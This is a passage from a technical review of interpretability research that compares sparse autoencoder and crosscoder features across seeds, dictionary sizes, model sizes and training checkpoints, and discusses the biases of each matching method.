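*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares SAE dictionaries by the cosine between their directions. Its main measure is stricter and counts two latents as matched only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. In the table, "strong emotion" is closer to "anger" than to "grief", so this rule also gives three out of four. The choice of rule makes little difference between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced many-to-one matching with one-to-one matching, the two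 sets of matched latents overlapped almost completely (0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1). Between models of different sizes, several small-model latents may more often have the same nearest neighbour in the larger model, so the rule could matter more.

### Latents that split, and latents that act differently

Matching with a similarity threshold can count a latent as missing when it has only split into finer ones. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) considered several latents that divide up a coarser latent's tokens and fire on them as strongly as it does. They found that the similarity between the coarse latent and a finer one is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the finer latent's share of the coarse latent's total squared activation. (They use a version of correlation that doesn't subtract the averages, which makes little difference for latents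 that are rarely active.) A split into two equal parts gives 0.71 for each part, a split into three gives 0.58, and a split into ten gives 0.32. With a threshold of 0.7, a "French" latent that splits evenly into three therefore counts as missing, although adding the three parts together recovers it exactly.

To handle such cases, Suvorikova and colleagues let each latent spread its weight over several partners. A latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and an algorithm moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other, with as little movement between dissimilar latents as possible. In one comparison of two SAEs trained on the same tiny language model, both had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second covered almost everything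 the first did and other things as well. Asymmetric figures like these would be well suited to testing whether a smaller model's features are a subset of a larger model's, but the researchers applied the method only to SAEs trained on the same model.

Two latents with similar activations can still have different effects on the model's output. If everything after the SAE's layer were linear, the similarity of their effects would equal their activation similarity times the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. With an activation similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5, the effects would have a similarity of only 0.45. Real models aren't linear, so this is an approximation.

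*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents by direction between SAEs trained on the same image model from different seeds, then tested whether removing a latent and removing its match changed the model's output in the same way. Depending on the model and layer, 12%, 41% or 70% of the matched pairs passed, compared with almost none of the control pairs. A matching direction is therefore some evidence of a matching effect, but often poor evidence, even within the same model. There is no reason to expect better agreement between a small model and a large one.

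### How much recurs when size stays the same

The share of matched latents needs a same-size baseline, as do Wang and colleagues' best-match scores. If an SAE trained on the large model has only a 30% chance of finding each feature, about 70% of the small model's latents will have no match even if the large model has every feature the small model has.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs are much less reproducible than many researchers had assumed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Because both described the same activation space, they could be matched by comparing latents' directions instead of correlating activations. Paulo and Belrose found the best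 one-to-one matching twice, once using the latents' detecting directions and once using their writing directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. The cosine similarities fell into two separate groups, one high and one low, so most latents had either a clear counterpart or none. Each comparison used a single model, so differences between models can't explain any of the missing matches.

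Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activations well in an automated test. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions, but many that appeared in only one were also interpretable. An SAE can evidently miss a feature that another SAE finds in the same model.

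Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs, compared with 58% when there was only one other. To compare models of different sizes, a researcher could likewise train several SAEs on the large model and check whether each small-model latent has a counterpart in any of them. This would reduce the number of features that seem to be missing from the large model only because one SAE missed them.

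The baseline also depends on how the SAEs were made. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalize the sum of the strengths, as in the earlier formula, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Overlap also tended to be higher in smaller models. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore requires a baseline for each, made with the same kind of SAE.

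Those baselines should also include models trained from different seeds. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, latents matched less well when the model's seed changed than when only the SAEs changed. A fair test of inclusion would involve training two models of each size from different seeds, fitting an SAE to each, and checking whether a small model's latents have fewer matches in a large model than in the other small one.

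Even this test would probably be weakest for rare features, where many theories of scaling expect models to differ most. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by total squared activation and measured how much each contributed to the mismatch between seeds. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the lowest-ranked latents together accounted for about 10% of the activation but 28% to 40% of the mismatch. Rare features contribute little to total activation, so they are probably common among these hard-to-match latents.

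### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Researchers had earlier asked the same question about neurons, which can be compared without an SAE. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated the neurons of GPT-2 models of the same size that differed only in random seed. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in all the other models. Many of these had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter or to a position in the text.

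A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons emerge early in training and mostly persist. Disabling them increased the model's loss more than disabling other neurons did, so the model relies on them more.

Single neurons are a poor unit for testing inclusion because the baseline is so low. If 3% of a small model's neurons had counterparts in a large model, the same share might have counterparts in another small model. Superposition could explain the low baseline, since two networks can have the same features but mix them differently in their neurons.

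### Separating dictionary size from model size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model to examine what a larger SAE adds. They moved latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Some, which they called novel latents, improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it had missed. Others, which they called reconstruction latents, resembled latents the smaller SAE already had. Adding these duplicated information, but they could replace the latents they resembled.

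A latent in Gemma 2 9B with no partner in Gemma 2 2B may therefore be a novel latent that a larger dictionary would also have found in the smaller model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs on the directions of other SAEs' latents and found that many latents broke down into more basic ones. They concluded that no dictionary size gives the correct list of a model's features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is such a list and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They assume that a model represents each text as a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, and they call the items on this list atomic features. Suppose that an SAE has room for only $m$ of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. If the features occur apart from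 each other often enough, and the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, the SAE recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The sum on the right is the total frequency of the features that don't fit. It shrinks as $m$ grows, so a larger dictionary is certain to contain the features guaranteed to a smaller one, along with some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

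If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the sum on the right is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition holds for a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Making the dictionary 256 times as large therefore gives only 16 times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

To test the principle, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They then looked for matches to the latents of the 4,096-latent SAE in each of the five larger SAEs. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 73% of the latents had matches in all five for Google's model and 69% for Nvidia's. When they matched latents by activations instead, the shares were 60% and 66%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

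This seems to conflict with Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger dictionaries agree less. But the 4,096-entry dictionary holds mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently firing latents were the ones every SAE shared. Peng and colleagues also gave each latent more potential partners by searching larger dictionaries, and didn't require the detecting and writing directions to agree. Both results fit a dictionary with a stable core of common features and an unstable remainder that grows as the dictionary does. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found a similar core in a model of chemical structures. In the model's early layers, more than 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents reappeared in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

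### Coarse features that vanish and return

The recovery principle also applies to feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen when one latent for base64 became several. If "French", "French prose" and "French verse" are all atomic features, a large enough dictionary should have a latent for each. The "French" latent might disappear in a medium-sized dictionary, but it should reappear in a larger one.

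Peng and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. An SAE with one latent for this group learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two, it does best with one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can represent each feature separately, so one latent again fires on all pets.

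They found this pattern for inputs beginning with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of inputs that activated the broad "a" latent in dictionaries of three sizes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the inputs that the broad latent no longer did.

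However, the number of latents each SAE could use per input might also explain the dip. The limit was 32 for the smaller SAEs and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. An SAE limited to few latents per input does better with one latent for "pet and dog" than with two. The splitting may therefore have come mainly from this limit and less from dictionary size.

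The usual sign of refinement is a coarse latent that appears in a small model's dictionary but not in a large one's. However, if the large model's SAE has the wrong size or too few active latents, the latent could be missing even though the model represents the coarse feature. Before concluding that the large model has replaced the feature, a researcher would have to train SAEs with more entries and more active latents on that model and check whether the latent returns.

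Peng and colleagues suggest that the same principle might apply to models, with larger ones learning a growing subset of a common list of features, which would be a strong form of inclusion. They didn't test this by varying model size, but they did match latents between the largest dictionaries of their two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5. Shared latents included one for mechanical bearings and one for trade tariffs. Without a same-model baseline for dictionaries of this size, it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from differences between the models.

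### Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to match SAE latents between language models of different sizes. For one pair, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, they used ready-made SAEs with 32,768 latents each. They ran both models on 30,000 tokens of web text and matched each latent in the smaller model to the latent in the larger one whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

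They then filtered the pairs, usually keeping between 10% and 30%. They removed latents whose strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or line breaks. They also removed pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common and pairs in which several latents shared a partner.

For the remaining pairs, Lan and colleagues tested whether the latents were arranged similarly in the two models. They made a table for each model and compared the tables using SVCCA. Each row held the direction of one matched latent, whereas SVCCA usually uses one row per text. A high score means a linear map can carry much of the arrangement of directions in one model over to the other. They also computed a stricter measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether latents that are close together in one model are also close in the other.

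Almost all pairs of layers after the first scored well above randomly matched latents, and the middle layers scored highest. Some groups of latents for related words scored especially high. For 24 pairs that fired on emotion words, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Lan and colleagues got similar results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with an SVCCA of 0.70 between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195 for the same layers, so the distances between latents agreed much less.

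### Why the best-matched pairs can't settle inclusion

These scores show that the matched latents are arranged similarly in both models, but whether one model's features are a subset of the other's depends on the latents that don't match. In the comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 8,170 of the 32,768 pairs passed the token filters, and 4,796 remained after the team removed shared partners. If those 4,796 latents had exactly the same arrangement in both models, SVCCA would be 1, regardless of the other 27,972.

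The share of pairs that survive the filters is 15% for these two layers and ranges from 6% to 23% across all the layers compared. That share could be higher or lower than the share of latents with a good partner. The filters would remove a latent for the end of a sentence even if it were identical in both models, and a pair could survive with a correlation of just above 0.1.

The share of pairs that survive also depends heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on about 1% as much text, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived on average, even when both SAEs came from Pythia-70M. Comparing that model with itself therefore kept fewer pairs than comparing it with Pythia-160M had with better SAEs. By contrast, for a one-layer model trained on children's stories, about 80% of latents survived a lighter filter when only the SAE's seed differed. Lan and colleagues concluded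 that the unmatched parts could reflect either features that the models don't share or the SAEs' failure to find shared ones.

The text sample was also small, at 30,000 tokens. The ready-made SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents and activates 16 of them on each token, so its average latent fires about 15 times in a sample that size. Many rare latents would fire once or never. A latent that fires on a single token correlates perfectly with any latent in the other model that fires only on that token, even if the two respond to different things. Such accidental pairs would tend to lower SVCCA, and the scores changed little with 90,000 tokens, so the small sample isn't a serious problem for the reported similarity, but it would be for a count of shared features based on the same correlations.

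### Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same method more fully to Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They matched latents in two ways. For one-to-one matching, they repeatedly chose the most strongly correlated pair still available. For many-to-one matching, they paired each latent in the smaller model with its best match in the larger one, even if that match was already paired with another latent. They intended many-to-one matching to test whether the larger model's dictionary could contain all of the smaller one's.

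SVCCA peaked at 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with many-to-one matching, both between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Early layers scored about 0.35 with one-to-one matching, and random pairs scored between 0.005 and 0.034. RSA peaked at 0.22.

The many-to-one version starts from the smaller model, as a test of inclusion should. But SVCCA again measures how the pairs are arranged, not what share of latents have a good partner. The slight drop from 0.73 to 0.69 could come from latents that share a partner. If "anger" and "grief" have different directions in the small model but the same partner in the large one, their rows in the large model's table are identical, and no linear map can separate them. The drop may therefore mean that the large model's dictionary merges some latents, but it doesn't show how many.

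Son and colleagues also report the average correlation of the matched latents, which was about 0.60 in the middle layers before they filtered out latents for punctuation and the like. This average is closer to what a test of inclusion needs, but it can hide missing partners, as an average can in CCA. An average of 0.60 could mean that half of the latents have partners at 0.95 and the other half at 0.25, or that every latent has a partner at 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, half of the latents would count as matched in the first case and none in the second. Son and colleagues also don't compare this result with one from a second Gemma model of the same size, so it's unclear whether 0.60 is low.

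Dictionary size complicates any such comparison. Lan and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 latents for both Gemma models, or about 7.1 per dimension in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger. If the larger model has more features, the same number of latents has to cover more of them, and some features that it shares with the smaller model may not get a latent. The larger model is then more likely to appear to have lost features. Giving it a bigger dictionary makes it more likely to appear to have refined the smaller model's features, since some coarse latents may split.

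One could deal with this by keeping the small model's dictionary fixed and matching it against several increasingly large dictionaries from the large model. If the share of matched latents rises towards the same-size baseline, latents were probably missing because the large model's dictionary was too small. If the share levels off well below the baseline, the difference more likely lies in the models. Lan and colleagues varied the dictionaries for the Pythia pair, using 32 and then 64 latents per dimension in both models, and found no clear trend. But they used their own briefly trained SAEs and measured the similarity of the surviving pairs.

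An SVCCA of 0.73 doesn't support Son and colleagues' conclusion that developers could build interpretability tools on the 2-billion-parameter model and use them unchanged on the larger one. A tool that depends on a particular latent will work on the larger model only if that latent has a counterpart there with the same effect, and a similarity score averaged over thousands of latents can't guarantee that. Chen and colleagues found, using the same two models, that steering vectors for some languages had almost no effect after transfer, even with a map trained for the purpose.

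### Matching across many sizes

Each of these comparisons covers only two sizes, so a difference between the models could be a quirk of one of them. The closest work to tracking shared features across a wide range of sizes compares neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, ran each pair on about 10 million tokens, and looked for neurons that were each other's best match, which they call Rosetta neurons.

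Larger models have more neurons in common with each other, but these shared neurons make up a smaller proportion of the total. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest models to the largest, the total rises 50-fold, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. With these exponents, the number of Rosetta neurons rises 7- to 15-fold, so their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of what it was in the smallest models. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend, so the growth doesn't come just from having more neurons to choose from.

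To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that features compete for neurons, and that the most important ones get a neuron nearly to themselves. Different networks can then develop recognizably similar neurons for these features. Less important features share neurons in combinations that vary from network to network. As a model grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number that share neurons grows faster. The theory predicts that Rosetta neurons will respond to more specific things as models grow, and Dravid and colleagues found that they did. They also found that larger models had more Rosetta neurons specialized in areas such as code and mathematics.

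If this account is right, the features with their own neurons in a small model should also have them in a large one, since they are the most important in both. The measurements don't test this, because Dravid and colleagues matched small models only with small models and large ones only with large ones. Matching Pythia models of different sizes in the same way would show whether a Rosetta neuron in a small model has a counterpart in a large one. Even then, a Rosetta neuron that appears only in the larger model wouldn't have to represent a new feature, because the smaller model could already have the feature spread over several neurons.

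*ScopeSAE* (2026) counts SAE features instead of neurons. The count rose with model size across four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that larger models contain more separable factors. The experiments allowed more active latents per token in wider models, which may account for part of the increase. Like Huang and colleagues' count of Fourier modes, this count does not show whether the larger models contain the smaller ones' features.

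## Training one dictionary on several models or checkpoints

When researchers train a separate SAE on each model, they have to match the latents afterwards, and many latents have no match even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for all the models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to follow features through a model's layers and to compare models.

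### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder for a small and a large model takes both models' activations on the same token, $\mathbf{x}_S$ and $\mathbf{x}_L$, and computes a single strength for each latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i^S\cdot\mathbf{x}_S + \mathbf{w}_i^L\cdot\mathbf{x}_L + c_i\big).$$

It then reconstructs each model's activations from the same strengths, using a separate set of directions for each model:

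$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_S = \mathbf{b}_S + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^S, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_L = \mathbf{b}_L + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^L .$$

The models can have different widths, because $\mathbf{d}_i^S$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^L$ belong to different spaces. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}_S-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_S\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{x}_L-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_L\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^S\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^L\rVert\big).$$

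If a latent is useful for only one model, its direction in the other model adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers therefore use the lengths of the two directions to decide which model a latent belongs to. A common measure is the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^L\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^S\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^L\rVert},$$

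which is near 0 for a latent exclusive to the small model, near 1 for one exclusive to the large model, and near 0.5 for a shared one. The table gives three invented examples.

| Latent | Length in small model | Length in large model | $R$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.52 | Shared |
| French verse | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Exclusive to large |
| Digits | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Exclusive to small |

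If inclusion held and the labels were accurate, there would be no latents like "digits". The ratio also depends on the overall size of each model's activations. If the large model's activations were twice as big as the small model's, a feature that both models used equally would have $R = 0.67$, so researchers usually rescale the activations first.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents, and the two models shared the rest. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation.

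### Why the labels can mislead

Crosscoder training favours latents shared between models over latents exclusive to one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this by comparing how much each kind of latent reduces the error with the penalty it adds. If a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model that has the feature, at a penalty of 2 per model, then a latent shared by two models has a net benefit of 2, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 1. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, the crosscoder will therefore learn the shared one.

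An exclusive latent can compensate by firing more often, typically on several unrelated things. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. With synthetic data, they found that exclusive latents also fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but about equally often when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. They expect real models to have far more features than any dictionary has room for. A crosscoder could then leave out many features that only the small model has, and the small model's features would appear to be a subset of the larger model's.

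*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty can also cause the opposite error. One way is through what the paper calls complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it fires, and its true contribution to a model's activations has length $a$. The crosscoder chooses the length $d$ that minimizes $(a-d)^2+\lambda d$, which is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature of length 1 in the large model gets a length of 0.75, while the same feature with length 0.2 in the small model gets a length of zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the large model. This is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes, because the toy models of superposition suggest that small models have many of the same rare features as large ones, only more faintly.

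The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents for each model to represent a feature that both models have. A shared latent with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2, and two exclusive latents with length 1 each have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

Refinement can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose the small model has one "French" feature, while the large model has separate features for "French prose" and "French verse". One dictionary could have a latent for prose and a latent for verse, both of which decode to the same "French" direction in the small model. Both latents would count as shared, even though the small model has no separate features for prose and verse. Another dictionary could have two latents exclusive to the large model and a "French" latent exclusive to the small one, which would look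 as if the large model had gained two features and lost one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty. Researchers could detect the first case by checking whether several shared latents have nearly the same direction in the small model.

### Tests and remedies

Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling for latents that look exclusive to one model. It measures how much of a latent's direction is present in the other model's activations, relative to its own model's, when the latent fires. In a standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents seemed exclusive to the chat model, but many of them were hard to distinguish from shared latents on this test.

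The test involves looking for the chat model's direction in the base model, which makes sense only because the two models have nearly the same activation space. If the models had different widths, a researcher would have to fit a new direction in the other model, for instance by regressing that model's activations on how strongly the latent activates.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Their BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the highest-ranked latents across a batch of text, so training no longer pushes short directions to zero. Almost all of its exclusive latents passed the test. However, the crosscoder ranks latents by strength multiplied by the summed lengths of their directions, so a shared latent still has an advantage over an equally strong exclusive one.

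Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition between shared and exclusive latents. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same direction in both models, and set their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining exclusive latents became interpretable. A small and a large model of different widths can't have identical directions, but one could require the directions to have equal lengths.

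Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead divided the dictionary before training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one set of latents for model A, one for model B and one for both. Latents in A's set can neither read from B nor write to it. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than earlier designs, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

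Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B by training one dictionary on both. One latent in the set exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it appeared in all three training runs with different seeds. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama's exclusive set appeared in two of the three. To check that these latents were exclusive, the researchers used a linear stitch to transfer each one's direction into the other model, and neither direction changed the output in the same way there. But they note that Llama may still contain information about the Party's positions and represent it differently. Most of the latents in the exclusive sets didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

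The dedicated design is useful for finding differences, but the researcher chooses the size of each exclusive set in advance, so that size doesn't measure how many features are unique to a model. Researchers could still use the design to test inclusion indirectly. If a large model has every feature of a small one, giving the small model its own set of latents should hardly improve the reconstruction of its activations.

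### A dense and a mixture-of-experts model

Most crosscoder studies compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two five-layer language models trained independently on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. The other is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Both use the same number of parameters per token, so the mixture of experts has more in total.

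A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had near-zero cosine similarity. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models shared.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines. Independently trained models have no common coordinates, so even if their features matched perfectly, the cosines would be close to zero, typically within about 0.04 of it at a width of 512. For models of different widths, the cosine isn't defined. It is informative for a model and its fine-tuned version because the fine-tuned model starts with the original's coordinates.

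RSA would be more useful because it compares how the latents are arranged within each model. One could also fit a single linear map to half of the shared latents and test it on the other half. Neither check would explain why a few shared latents had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models, which random differences in coordinates would almost never produce.

Chaudhari and colleagues then designated some latents as shared and gave each the same direction in both models. This makes the cosine between the two directions 1 by construction, but it also forces two unrelated coordinate systems to use the same directions. The penalty ratio that had worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions, so they raised it to about 0.7.

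The final crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. If extra parameters just added features, the mixture of experts should have had more exclusive latents than the dense model. But the models differ in architecture as well as total size, and the cutoff was loose because a latent counted as exclusive to one model even if its direction vector in the other was up to 60% as long.

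### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest effort to build a common dictionary for independently trained language models. The team trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models split text into tokens differently, so they first cut the text into pieces that ended at a token boundary in all four models.

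Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Unlike in a crosscoder, each model also has its own strengths for the latents, but the same 128 latents are active for all the models on a given example. For half of the training examples, the method adds up the four models' strengths and picks the latents with the highest totals. It rescales the strengths first, because Gemma's large activations would otherwise make up 93% of the total. For the other half, it picks the latents using one randomly chosen model's strengths. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model, which a standard crosscoder handles badly. The loss also includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from every other model's strengths.

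The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the four models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues also measured how closely each latent's strengths correlated across models when latents were selected separately for each model. The median correlation was 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

Some of this agreement comes from the training objective. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing one model from another lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Even without that reward, training still pushed the models' features toward agreement by requiring the models to use the same active latents. *SharedSAE* therefore shows that these four models can share a dictionary, but it can't show how similar their features would be if training didn't push them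 to agree.

The latents also differed more between models in how they affect the output than in when they fire. For latents with clear descriptions, scores for how strongly each one affects the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. On a typical token, only 59 out of 128 latents were selected in all four models.

Ognev and colleagues also counted how many models used each latent on at least 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, all four models used 10,776 latents, two or three models used 1,650, and only one model used 1,144. The last group changed with sample size. Of the latents that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% were still specific to one model in the larger sample, 36% were shared, and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. A small text sample can therefore make shared features look specific to one model.

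None of this tests whether large models keep small models' features, because all four models are small. The team later attached three more small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Hunyuan-1.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, without changing the dictionary. They reached between 97% and 101% of the performance of their own SAEs. One could test inclusion with the same procedure by training the dictionary on a large model and then attaching a small one. Poor reconstruction would suggest that the small model has something the large one lacks. Good reconstruction would support inclusion only if the latents also fired on the same text in both models, because the small model's new encoder could otherwise activate them for something else.

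### Features that appear and disappear during training

Researchers can also study growth by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The length of a latent's direction at each checkpoint indicates how strongly the model has the feature at that point.

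Some features were already present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around training step 128 of 143,000, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 features from Pythia-160M, those that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31.

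Once formed, most features in Pythia-160M lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, but their directions turned by almost a right angle around step 1,000 and continued to rotate slowly afterwards. A fixed probe or steering vector might therefore stop working even though the model still has the feature.

Features of the same model look less stable under a different method. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched the latents across checkpoints. Of the latents found at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, they could follow 43% of the quarter with the most varied firing to the end of training, but only 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied firing. One SAE often lacks latents that another finds, so many of the features they lost track of may have survived.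 Crosscoders are biased the other way, towards latents that several checkpoints share, so the true survival rate could lie anywhere between the two results.

Stecher and colleagues also identified about 50 especially persistent latents in each model. Removing them together increased the loss much more than removing a similar number of narrow latents. In both models, the tokens on which these latents fired settled early, while their directions took much longer. The study analyses each model separately, but because the two models saw the same data and use the same tokens, one could check whether the 50 or so latents in Pythia-160M have counterparts in Pythia-410M.

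In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked at which features affect a model's choice of verb form, as in "the teachers near the desk are". They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much removing each latent would change the model's preference for the correct verb. For each latent, they calculated what share of its total effect came from each checkpoint.

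Across Pythia-1B checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a latent for the letters "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its effect faded during training. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features for particular word pieces generally gave way to features for grammatical categories, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A fading effect doesn't prove that a feature has disappeared, because the model may still represent word pieces but rely on them less for this task.

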